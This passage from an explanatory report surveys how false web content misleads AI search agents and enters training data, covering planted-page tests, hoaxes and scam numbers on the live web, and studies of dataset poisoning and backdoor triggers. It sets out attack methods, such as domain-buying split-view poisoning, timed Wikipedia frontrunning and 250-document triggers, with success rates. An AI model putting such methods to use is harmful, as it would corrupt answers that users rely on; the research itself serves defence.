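SafeSearch reports the most favourable result for extra searching. When GPT-4.1-mini could search up to three, six or nine times, the planted page's success rate stayed near 74%, because the agent often stopped early. When it had to use every search, the rate fell to 50% with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine. But the planted page appeared only in the first set of results, so each further search brought in clean pages.

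Chen and colleagues' test is harder for models, because a follow-up search close to the original question can return planted pages again. Models that searched more were not consistently safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and endorsed the false claim in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and endorsed it in 0.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the number of searches and attack success was only about 0.15. This comparison can't isolate the effect of searching, since the models differ in many other ways.

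In the Deep Research study, the false documents succeeded in 40.5% of reports when they arrived with the first search and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Later research evidently gave the agent a chance to replace an early error, though the agent may also give material more weight because it read it recently.

Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent check each finished report claim by claim. This lowered DeerFlow's failure rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checker searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could retrieve the false documents again and take them as support. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, combining the checker with a prompt to verify evidence gave a failure rate of 62%, slightly worse than either alone.

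| Test | Where the false material appears | Effect of further searching |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch | Only in the first search | Forced searches lower the success rate |
| Chen and colleagues | In searches close to the original question | Models that search more are not consistently safer |
| Zhu and colleagues | In searches to which it is relevant | Later research can displace it, but a checker can retrieve it again |

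Further searching thus helps when it reaches clean, relevant pages. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a supporting experiment. Follow-up searches often diluted the effect of a single planted page, but attacks succeeded significantly more often when one coordinated page appeared in the results of every query. Widespread copying can produce the same pattern without any coordination. For example, if one site invents a ferry refund number, a second search may find the correct procedure on the consumer office's page, but if twenty scrapers have copied the number, that search may just find another copy.

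A convincing false answer can also make an agent stop searching early. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that each required combining several records, such as delivery logs and certificates. Adding one summary with a false answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, although the true records were still available and it found at least one of them every time.

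The task favours the false summary, because no single document states the true answer. When the researchers added a report that stated it, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% in a matched test. When they gave the model all the records directly, its accuracy reached 91% despite the false summary. The model could usually work out the answer but often failed to gather or use the evidence.

Bi and colleagues measured how often agents checked a suspicious brand, counting a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that was not planted. Agents did this in about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the cautious one. In 23 of the runs with the cautious prompt, the agent first accepted the false claim and then made such a check, and 17 of those runs ended without a recommendation. This is encouraging, but 23 runs are too few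 for a reliable rate.

### The chance of exposure and the effect once exposed

All these tests either guarantee that the agent encounters false material or make it much more likely than on the open web. Their rates therefore mainly describe the effect of exposure. Estimating how often users receive a bad answer requires multiplying that effect by the probability that an agent encounters such a page on the open web.

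Zhu and colleagues measured how often agents retrieved false documents and how often they then adopted the false conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro as the model, DeerFlow retrieved at least one false document in 94% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. WebThinker retrieved at least one in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. Most of WebThinker's advantage with this model came from retrieving false documents less often, rather than from rejecting them more often once retrieved.

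On the web, the chance of exposure is usually far lower, and it varies by subject. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them in data voids. The percentages in the first two rows are invented for illustration.

| Questions | Number | Chance of exposure | Effect once exposed | Answers that adopt the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered topics | 900 | 1% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Data voids | 100 | 50% | 60% | 30 |
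| All | 1,000 | 5.9% | 54% | 31.8 |

Of the exposed answers, 54% adopt the false claim, but these make up only about 3% of all answers. Nearly all of these errors come from data voids, where exposure is more likely and has a larger effect. Multiplying the chance of exposure in a data void by an effect measured on well-covered topics would therefore underestimate the error rate there.

Pages planted on the open web measure the chance of exposure more directly, because the search engine's results determine whether the agent encounters them. SafeSearch's 4.3% can't serve as that chance, because it counts sites that look like content farms, regardless of what they say about the question. Citation audits don't measure it either, since an agent can read a page without citing it.

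## Trials and fraud cases on the live web

A page planted on the open web can mislead an AI tool only if a search system finds it and ranks it high enough for the tool to open. Researchers, journalists and fraudsters have all managed this. One documented success shows that a planted page can influence an AI tool's answer, but not how often this happens, because people seldom publicise the pages that no tool picked up.

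*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a trial that reported its failures as well as its successes. Researchers made up a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. A made-up concept is an easy case because it has no competing pages, and most published trials share that advantage.

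### A site of invented statistics

In March 2026, the search researcher Metehan Yesilyurt opened StateGlobe, a website of statistics on subjects such as marketing and web technology in 200 countries. A language model invented every figure. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a program that paired 300 topics with the 200 countries and had the model write a page for each pair, with five statistics and three paragraphs of analysis. Probably nobody has ever collected real figures for many of these pairs, so the site may have filled thousands of data voids. A later account, *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026), gives 50,000 pages instead, and a total cost of about $50 that includes 15,000 list articles added afterwards.

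Google indexed almost the whole site within a week, but after two Google updates the site nearly vanished from Google's results. ChatGPT still kept opening the site's pages. According to Yesilyurt, ChatGPT collects candidate pages from its search sources and its own stored copies, then reranks them itself, so a Google penalty does not necessarily keep a page out of ChatGPT's answers.

| What Yesilyurt counted | Number | What it means |
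|---|---|---|
| Requests from GPTBot in the first 12 hours | Over 29,000 | OpenAI's crawler copied pages |
| Requests from all bots in 30 days, to early October | Over 600,000 | Software of any kind visited |
| Requests from ChatGPT-User in the same 30 days | About 72,000 | ChatGPT opened a page while answering someone |
| Visits from ChatGPT since March | Over 10,000 | Someone followed a link in ChatGPT |
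| Domains that link to the site | Over 330 | Other sites, including those of Shopify and DHL, sent readers there |

The 72,000 requests, about 2,400 a day, are not a count of misled users, because ChatGPT can open several pages for one answer and use none of them. The 10,000 visits are better evidence that the site appeared in answers, because people normally need a link to follow.

Anyone can write a program that calls itself ChatGPT-User, so in March Yesilyurt's server checked visitors' network addresses against OpenAI's published lists. The October count comes from Cloudflare, which hosts the site.

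The invented figures then spread beyond AI answers. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026) documents them in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian influencer community. Yesilyurt calls this "citation laundering". A reader of the research note sees a bank's name beside the number and has no reason to suspect that a language model made it up.

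The link between ChatGPT and these documents is an inference. Whoever wrote them could have found StateGlobe through Google in its first weeks, or through a site that links to it. In *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, Cornelißen (2026) also objects that Yesilyurt does not identify the article or the financial group, that outsiders can't check the measurements, and that the trial examined only ChatGPT.

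Yesilyurt built StateGlobe before going to work for Peec AI in June. Peec AI serves companies that want to appear in AI answers, so it benefits from evidence that publishing statistics helps them do so. On 7 October, its software ranked StateGlobe second for visibility, behind the established statistics company Statista, but the ranking covered only a few prompts, which Yesilyurt had picked.

The homepage carried a notice about the experiment, but Yesilyurt encoded it so that browsers would display it and most crawlers would not read it, in case OpenAI's crawler used it to discount the pages. Anyone who followed a link from ChatGPT straight to a page of statistics would also have missed the notice. Yesilyurt acknowledges that none of the people whose questions led ChatGPT to the site had agreed to take part.

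### Hot dogs, paperweights and a product that did not exist

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a web article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota championship that Germain had made up. The Donut (2026), a newsletter, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT repeated the ranking as fact within 24 hours, while Claude did not. Google's AI Overviews still repeated it after several articles had explained the hoax. Germain then invented a ranking of hula-hooping traffic police, and that worked as well.

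The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the same trial. Both accounts rest on Germain's reporting, so they count as one source. The BBC wasn't selling a remedy, but a successful hoax makes a better story than a failed one. The subject was harmless, so probably nobody lost anything by believing the answer.

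A demonstration on Chinese television was closer to ordinary commerce. Tang and colleagues, who traced the network of paid articles in China, report that China Central Television's consumer-rights broadcast of 15 March 2026 featured a GEO service that, within days, got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. Because the product did not exist, honest reviews cannot explain the recommendations. The broadcast is therefore better evidence that GEO services influence recommendations than the rates at which assistants name real clients, who may have earned some of their mentions.

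The broadcaster was exposing the trade and did not sell such a service itself. Three days later, the newspaper *Securities Times* described vendors who distribute articles to a dozen content platforms and promise to make the client the assistant's answer. Its headline put the price of poisoning an AI model at 9.9 yuan, less than two dollars. China's internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI and classed malicious GEO marketing as data poisoning.

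Trials like these are hard to score. Ahrefs, which sells search-ranking tools, invented a brand called Xarumei and planted stories about it. In one, posted on Reddit, a pricing error had cut a paperweight's price from $36,000 to $199. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, Perplexity and Grok repeated the false claims about founders, cities and pricing errors.

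Search Engine Journal disputes some of the marks that Ahrefs gave. Perplexity lost marks for confusing the brand Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi, which could have been a sensible guess at a misspelling. Claude scored 100% for scepticism about Xarumei, but it had refused or failed to open the brand's website. Claude's resistance to the hot-dog story may likewise have depended more on what it retrieved than on how it judged the page. Not opening a false page protects a tool from it, but is not evidence that the tool can recognise one.

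### A false report that other sites copied

In all these trials, people deliberately invented the false material. Ray, who works in search optimisation, describes a case in *The AI Slop Loop* that may not have involved a deliberate hoax. Ray asked Perplexity for recent news in the field, and it described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system, including the qualities that Google was supposedly now rewarding.

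No such update had happened. Google had not named its core updates for years, and Ray recognised the mistake at once. Perplexity cited two machine-written posts on search agencies' blogs. The story had spread across several websites, and Ray suspects that AI systems were scanning the industry's news and rewriting it.

This is the same copying error as in the ferry story, but here a language model probably wrote both the original and the copies. A reader who didn't know what Ray knew would have seen two agencies that appeared to agree. Ray's account doesn't establish which blog published first, or whether either agency checked the story. But the agencies had a motive to publish quickly, since articles on Google's updates attract site owners who might hire them.

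### Cloned shops

In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, had found ChatGPT linking to fake shops. When asked for popular bags from the British retailer Russell & Bromley, ChatGPT could return a list of styles and prices in which some links led to clones of the retailer's site. The clones copied the site's layout, added words such as "official" to the brand's name in their addresses, and offered discounts of up to 80%. The fraudsters took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

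Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January, and the retailer Next had absorbed it, leaving no official site. Customers kept searching for the shop, and only the clones filled that data void. However, Ask Silver also found ChatGPT linking to clones of Dunelm, a furnishings retailer that still trades and has its own site, so a genuine site is evidently not enough to keep clones out of ChatGPT's answers.

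The clones were on the open web, where an ordinary search could have found them without any change to the model behind ChatGPT. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the model, but this is a guess.

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tried to measure how often AI tools link to risky sites. In September 2026 it asked three tools the same questions about 151 brands, in two rounds. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, quotes some of the questions, such as "Does [brand] ship internationally?" Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

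Podqi used a broad definition of a risky site, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. It covered shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains. An abandoned domain may be harmless today, but if a fraudster bought it later, an old recommendation would lead to a working fake shop. Podqi also counted answers that named a risky site only to warn against it.

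About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. So about one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky shop. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

The rate rose to 16% for questions about international delivery and regional sites. Some tools invented regional shops for brands that had none, and a fraudster could later register the invented addresses. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Both differences fit the data void explanation, since there are fewer genuine pages about a small brand or its supposed shop in another country.

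Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and the broad definition makes that problem look larger. The figures also changed quickly, with the share of answers containing a risky site falling from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. Podqi wrote the questions itself, so its percentages apply to those questions, not to what shoppers usually ask. Antipov notes that the test didn't measure how many people followed the links or lost money. AI companies could investigate the first from their own records, but investigating the second would require asking fraud victims how they found the shop.

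### False phone numbers on real websites

The invented ferry refund line closely resembles real scams involving airlines. In December 2025, Aurascape, an AI security company, described what it believes to be the first real campaign to make AI tools present scam phone numbers as airlines' official lines. The fraudsters placed their pages on hacked government and university sites and on popular blogs. Stating the false number on a page was enough, without any hidden instructions. Gizmodo reports that the numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and that callers reached the scammers.

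Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a similar method aimed at customers of banks and payment services. The scammers put PDF "support guides" on hacked sites, including government and educational ones, to benefit from those sites' standing with search engines. In some cases, AI features in search engines listed the scammers' numbers as the place to report fraud, so fraud victims could end up calling other scammers. Graphika, an analysis firm, monitored this activity itself, so its report corroborates Aurascape's, unlike Gizmodo's retelling. Graphika and Aurascape both sell services to companies worried about such threats. Fake support numbers were still a problem in September 2026, when another campaign, called Dark Sourcery, became public.

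In these cases, the fraudsters put a fake airline phone number on a legitimate organization's domain. The simplest advice for an agent, to prefer official domains, therefore fails. The tactic also exploits the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found in language models. Blocklists are little use either, because nobody wants to block a whole university's domain over one planted file. An agent would do better to accept an airline's phone number only from the airline's own site.

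This fraud predates AI search. Gizmodo points out that con artists have planted false phone numbers in Google's results for years. A caller looking at a list of search results can notice that two pages give different numbers, but an AI answer may offer only one.

### When the agent can pay

In the shop and telephone frauds, a person still has to act before losing any money. A shopper who follows ChatGPT's link to a cloned shop sees the strange web address and the 80% discount, and can leave before entering card details. An agent with permission to pay removes that check unless it asks the user to approve the purchase.

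Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test of nine AI models as Christmas shoppers. Over 6,156 runs, the models paid for a plainly fake offer about 2,300 times, or 37%. Only Claude Opus avoided it every time. If every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time. Because this was a test, it doesn't show that agents are losing their users' money to fraud at that rate.

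Multiplying this 37% by Podqi's one answer in twenty would also give a poor estimate of losses, because Podqi's questions concerned where to shop and many of its risky sites were probably more convincing than an obviously fake deal. The two results suggest that a warning in the text of an answer offers limited protection. ChatGPT warned the user in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, the best rate of the three tools, but a warning helps only if whoever makes the payment heeds it.

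Installing software carries a different risk, because a malicious program can keep doing damage after the task is over. In Chen and colleagues' side experiment, some models accepted invented add-ons, a step that comes before installation. Those models only had to give an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that could install an add-on would have done so.

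## Copied and altered pages in training data

Copied pages can also reach a model through its training data. If an altered copy replaces the original there, the model may learn the alteration as fact. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly with small models and text they planted themselves.

### What crawlers can collect

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites and of 3,668 news outlets assessed by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. About 10.6% of the million sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, as did 34.2% of the news outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Some publishers, including the *Wall Street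 Journal* and *Le Monde*, sell access through licensing agreements and admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

A crawler that a publisher blocks can still collect copies of the publisher's articles from other sites. If scraper sites block GPTBot as rarely as the low-rated news outlets do (3.7%), the crawler could collect a blocked article from a single scraper 96% of the time. With two scrapers whose owners decide independently, it could collect the article from at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The 3.7% is only a guess for scraper sites, but someone who took the text from another site has little reason to protect it.

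A quality filter will usually keep a faithful copy. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and contains the passages that a model scored highest for educational value.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not measure whether copies fill the gap. They found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of the text in FineWeb's 2020 release and 0.26% in its 2025 release, but do not claim that blocking caused the fall. FineWeb depends on Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, so the 55.4% figure for GPTBot doesn't apply to it directly. The count also assigns each passage to the address where the crawler found it, so if a scraper's copy replaced a *Harbour Post* article, the count would show a loss of high-quality news even though the words were still in the dataset.

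They also found that the share of FineWeb text that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, despite the blocking. This could mean that copies replaced the blocked pages, but the same rise would occur if people or language models had published more educational pages. To test this directly, researchers could take articles that an outlet published after it blocked CCBot and search FineWeb for near-duplicates at other addresses.

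Blocking also came too late to keep older articles out. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected by Common Crawl before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl's crawler from those pages by August 2025. When an outlet starts blocking after a crawl, its old text stays in the archive without any later corrections. If the *Harbour Post* had blocked crawlers on the Tuesday, the archive could contain its figure of 4,000 but not the 1,400 that replaced it.

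### Why developers remove duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) showed how much repeated text remained in well-known datasets. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 13.63% of the documents were near-duplicates of others. In C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, the share was 3.04%, and one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. The makers of both datasets had already removed some duplicates with cruder methods. For RealNews, they had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so a copy with a different dateline could go undetected.

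Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on C4 with and without the duplicates. When the model trained on the original data wrote without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens (words or word fragments) belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Deduplication cut this to between 0.1% and 0.2%, without making the models worse at predicting new text.

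Repeated text was especially easy to extract. Given the opening of a duplicated text, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. RT's articles exist in many copies, which may help explain why the Digital Forensic Research Lab could get one of Meta's models to reproduce an RT article.

By 2022, most developers of larger models who described their training data had used some form of deduplication, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open language model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that deduplication reduces memorisation, but suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. A review, *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), describes removing duplicate documents, paragraphs and sentences, and cites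 research in favour of combining all three. The exact deduplication settings used for the leading commercial models are harder to establish, because many developers do not publish details of their training data.

### Which version survives

Lee and colleagues did publish their settings, which makes it possible to work out what their method would do to altered copies. It has three steps:

1. The program uses MinHash to compare the five-word shingles of the documents.
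2. It flags a pair with similarity s as a possible match with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This is nearly 100% at a similarity of 0.9 but under 2% at 0.6.
3. It accepts the match if the edit similarity is above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

A 1,000-word article has 996 five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them and creates five new ones, so the two versions share 991 of 1,001 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.99. The table compares this change with others, on the assumption that each word is one token and no shingle repeats. The similarity for the reworded copy is the median that Metales and colleagues measured when phi4 rewrote news articles.

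| Copy of a 1,000-word article | Shingle similarity | Chance of being flagged | Edit similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 0.99 | Nearly 100% | 0.999 | Duplicate, so one version goes |
| A false 100-word paragraph added at the end | 0.91 | Nearly 100% | 0.91 | Duplicate, so one version goes |
| The last 300 words cut | 0.70 | 29% | 0.70 | Both stay |
| Reworded by a language model | 0.04 | Nearly 0% | Low | Both stay |

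The method therefore merges pages that disagree about a fact but keeps a shortened reprint that adds nothing. This is acceptable in a tool for reducing repetition, since two pages that differ by one word share nearly all their text.

Suppose a crawl contains 31 versions of an article, 28 of them accurate and three with the same altered figure. If a deduplication program keeps one version at random, it keeps an altered one about 10% of the time (3 in 31). On average, the altered share of the text stays the same, but a model trained on the result no longer gets a large majority of accurate versions for each article. Across 1,000 such articles, about 97 would remain only in altered form, with no accurate version from the group to contradict them.

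A rule that kept the longest version, instead of a random one, would favour pages with added paragraphs, and a rule that kept the newest would favour scrapers that put a new date on old text. Corrected pages get no priority. Most copies of the ferry story still give the uncorrected figure of 4,000, so a random choice would probably discard the corrected page.

Lee and colleagues also tested a method that deletes passages instead of whole documents. When two documents share at least 50 consecutive tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of them. On the ferry fraudster's page, the copied paragraphs might disappear, but the false deadline and phone number would stay because they appear nowhere else. If the method deleted the paragraphs from the *Harbour Post* instead, the fraudster's page would have the only full copy of the reporting.

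Lee and colleagues warn that attribution text often repeats across documents, so deleting repeated passages could also remove only the attribution and leave a model to learn the content without it. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Changing a dataset from outside

A scraper's errors enter a dataset by chance, but an attacker would want some assurance that a particular page will be included. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get that assurance.

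The first weakness affects datasets that list web addresses and leave each developer to download the content. Many image datasets work this way because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. The content at an address can change after the dataset's makers have listed it. If a domain expires, whoever buys it can serve any picture to later downloaders. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning.

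"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets distributed as lists of image links and captions. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some domains had lapsed by then. To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, the researchers bought several domains from each dataset and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only error messages.

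They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. This shows that altering a very small share of a dataset can matter, but the attack targeted single pictures and is little evidence about written facts.

A search for real attacks on two datasets found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. The owner was probably not thinking about AI training, but anyone who downloaded the dataset's images from that domain would have received advertisements labelled with the old captions.

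Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so later changes don't alter an existing archive. But an attacker can edit a page just before it is saved, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning and studied on Wikipedia. At the time, Wikipedia archived its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, taking articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be saved to within about half an hour. If an attacker added a false sentence shortly before then, the snapshot would keep it even if an editor removed it from the article soon afterwards.

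They estimated from past edits, without changing any articles, that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. Both estimates consider only timing, and in practice Wikipedia would limit or ban an account that tried to edit so many pages. A copy made at an unlucky moment, like the sister paper's reprint of the ferry story, has the same effect without any attacker.

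Only part of this problem has a working fix. Six datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The most widely used download program can check these hashes, but the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict check would reject the other 1.8 million, although the owners had only resized or re-encoded many of them. Three newer datasets were released without hashes even after the researchers had published their warning.

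For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended archiving articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had time to undo bad edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem. A one-day wait would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

Neither repair suits a general web crawl, which has no trusted original version and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept an item only if many different websites carry it, so that an attacker would need to control more sites. Scrapers weaken this idea considerably because they can spread one false page to many domains at no cost to its author, and a network like Pravda exists to do this.

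### A few hundred documents can plant a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used backdoors to test how much bad text a model needs to see in training to be affected. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the trigger. In the main experiment, the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

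Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest model was still vulnerable, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

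Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. In the other, poisoned examples trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The result has limits even for triggers. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas documents on the web would first have to get past filters. A filter that removes gibberish might catch many of them, but deduplication probably would not, because they have little in common besides the trigger.

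An attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary pages do not contain, so clean text does not teach the model a competing response. But a false claim about the capital of France competes with every page that names Paris, and a bigger dataset contains more of those pages. It therefore does not follow that 250 web pages can make a model learn a falsehood.

A data void may be closer to the trigger case. If no reliable page gives a ferry refund number, the dataset has no correct number to offset the false one, however large it is. A few hundred pages, or even fewer, might then be enough for a model to learn the false number. This is a guess from how the experiment works, since Souly and colleagues did not plant any factual claims.

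### Teaching a model something false

Medical misinformation is closer to what a careless or dishonest website might add. Alber and colleagues poisoned the medical text in models' training data in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide to using such models in clinics, describes what appears to be the same study and adds that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

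The dose is a percentage, so it is hard to compare with Souly's 250 documents. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, or 2,600 articles of 1,000 tokens each. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, it is 100,000 articles. A single percentage can't show whether the effect depends on the percentage or the number of articles. Larger datasets offer some protection in the first case but none in the second.

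The Pravda network published far more than 100,000 articles in 2024, but they covered many different subjects and most were copies. Deduplication would remove many of the copies unless someone had reworded them.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested repetition more directly. They further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 subjects. Each question had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The texts included encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false answer.

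| Share of the texts giving the false answer | How often the models then gave it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even split. Model size made little difference across the range tested. As the share of false texts rose, false answers mostly replaced correct ones, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the models had learned the false answer rather than merely become less certain. They often switched abruptly, and with only false texts the change was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

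These percentages are shares of the extra training data, which contained only texts on the chosen subjects, not shares of everything a model reads. The nearest equivalent for a scraped error is the share of pages on the same point that repeat it. That share may be well below 10% on a well-covered subject, but it could be close to 100% in a data void, where the model might also have no earlier knowledge for the error to displace.

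The table also suggests why deduplication's random choice of which version to keep could matter. Three altered versions in a group of 31 are roughly the 10% dose, at which false answers were rare. If deduplication keeps only an altered version, the group's dose becomes 100%. But a model would then train on the claim once, whereas Churina's models trained on hundreds of texts on each subject, so the higher rates should not be applied to a single surviving page.

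A developer might not notice such damage. In Churina's experiment, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stayed mostly stable, although scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. Early in the training, the models could write coherent justifications for their wrong answers, for instance that helium has four protons. The change carried over only partly to other languages. In Russian, correct answers to the same questions also became rarer, but more of the answers were unclear rather than repetitions of the English falsehood.

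Churina's team did not compare copies with independent sources, as Metales and colleagues point out in their work on models that learn from a stream of news. The results therefore don't show whether a model learns a false claim as well from 50 copies of one article as from 50 articles written separately, which is the comparison most relevant to scraper sites. All the models tested are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

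### A phrase that nobody planted

The best-documented accidental case is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The papers had two columns, and the software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

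The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. The two errors were apparently unrelated, so two papers can share the phrase without one having copied the other.

To test whether language models had learned the term, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. From what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

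That conclusion is plausible but not certain. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and GPT-2 on a different collection of web pages, but GPT-3 is also much larger, and larger models may memorise more rare text. Asking a model to complete a snippet of an old paper is also an easy way to bring out a memorised phrase, so the test does not show how often a model would use the term when helping a scientist write a new paper.

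By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which became more common in the 2020s. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research, describes it as a "fingerprint" that can point to a paper mill, a business that produces fake scientific papers. The phrase may have come from earlier papers in some cases and from a language model in others. The count alone doesn't show which.

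Journals have not responded consistently. The publisher Elsevier first defended the wording in one paper, then later issued a correction. Papers that keep the phrase, and any copies of them, can enter the next crawl and give future models more examples to learn from. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would be easy, but it would also remove the articles that explain why it is wrong.

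## Tests of defences

A model that counts copies as separate sources may still judge claims well if software removes the copies first. Metales and colleagues tested this on a continual learner, a small model that kept training on a stream of news reports. Before the learner trained on a claim, a second model, the judge, used the reports received so far to decide whether the claim was true. The judge saw either every report or only the earliest one from each chain of copies.

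### One report from each copy chain

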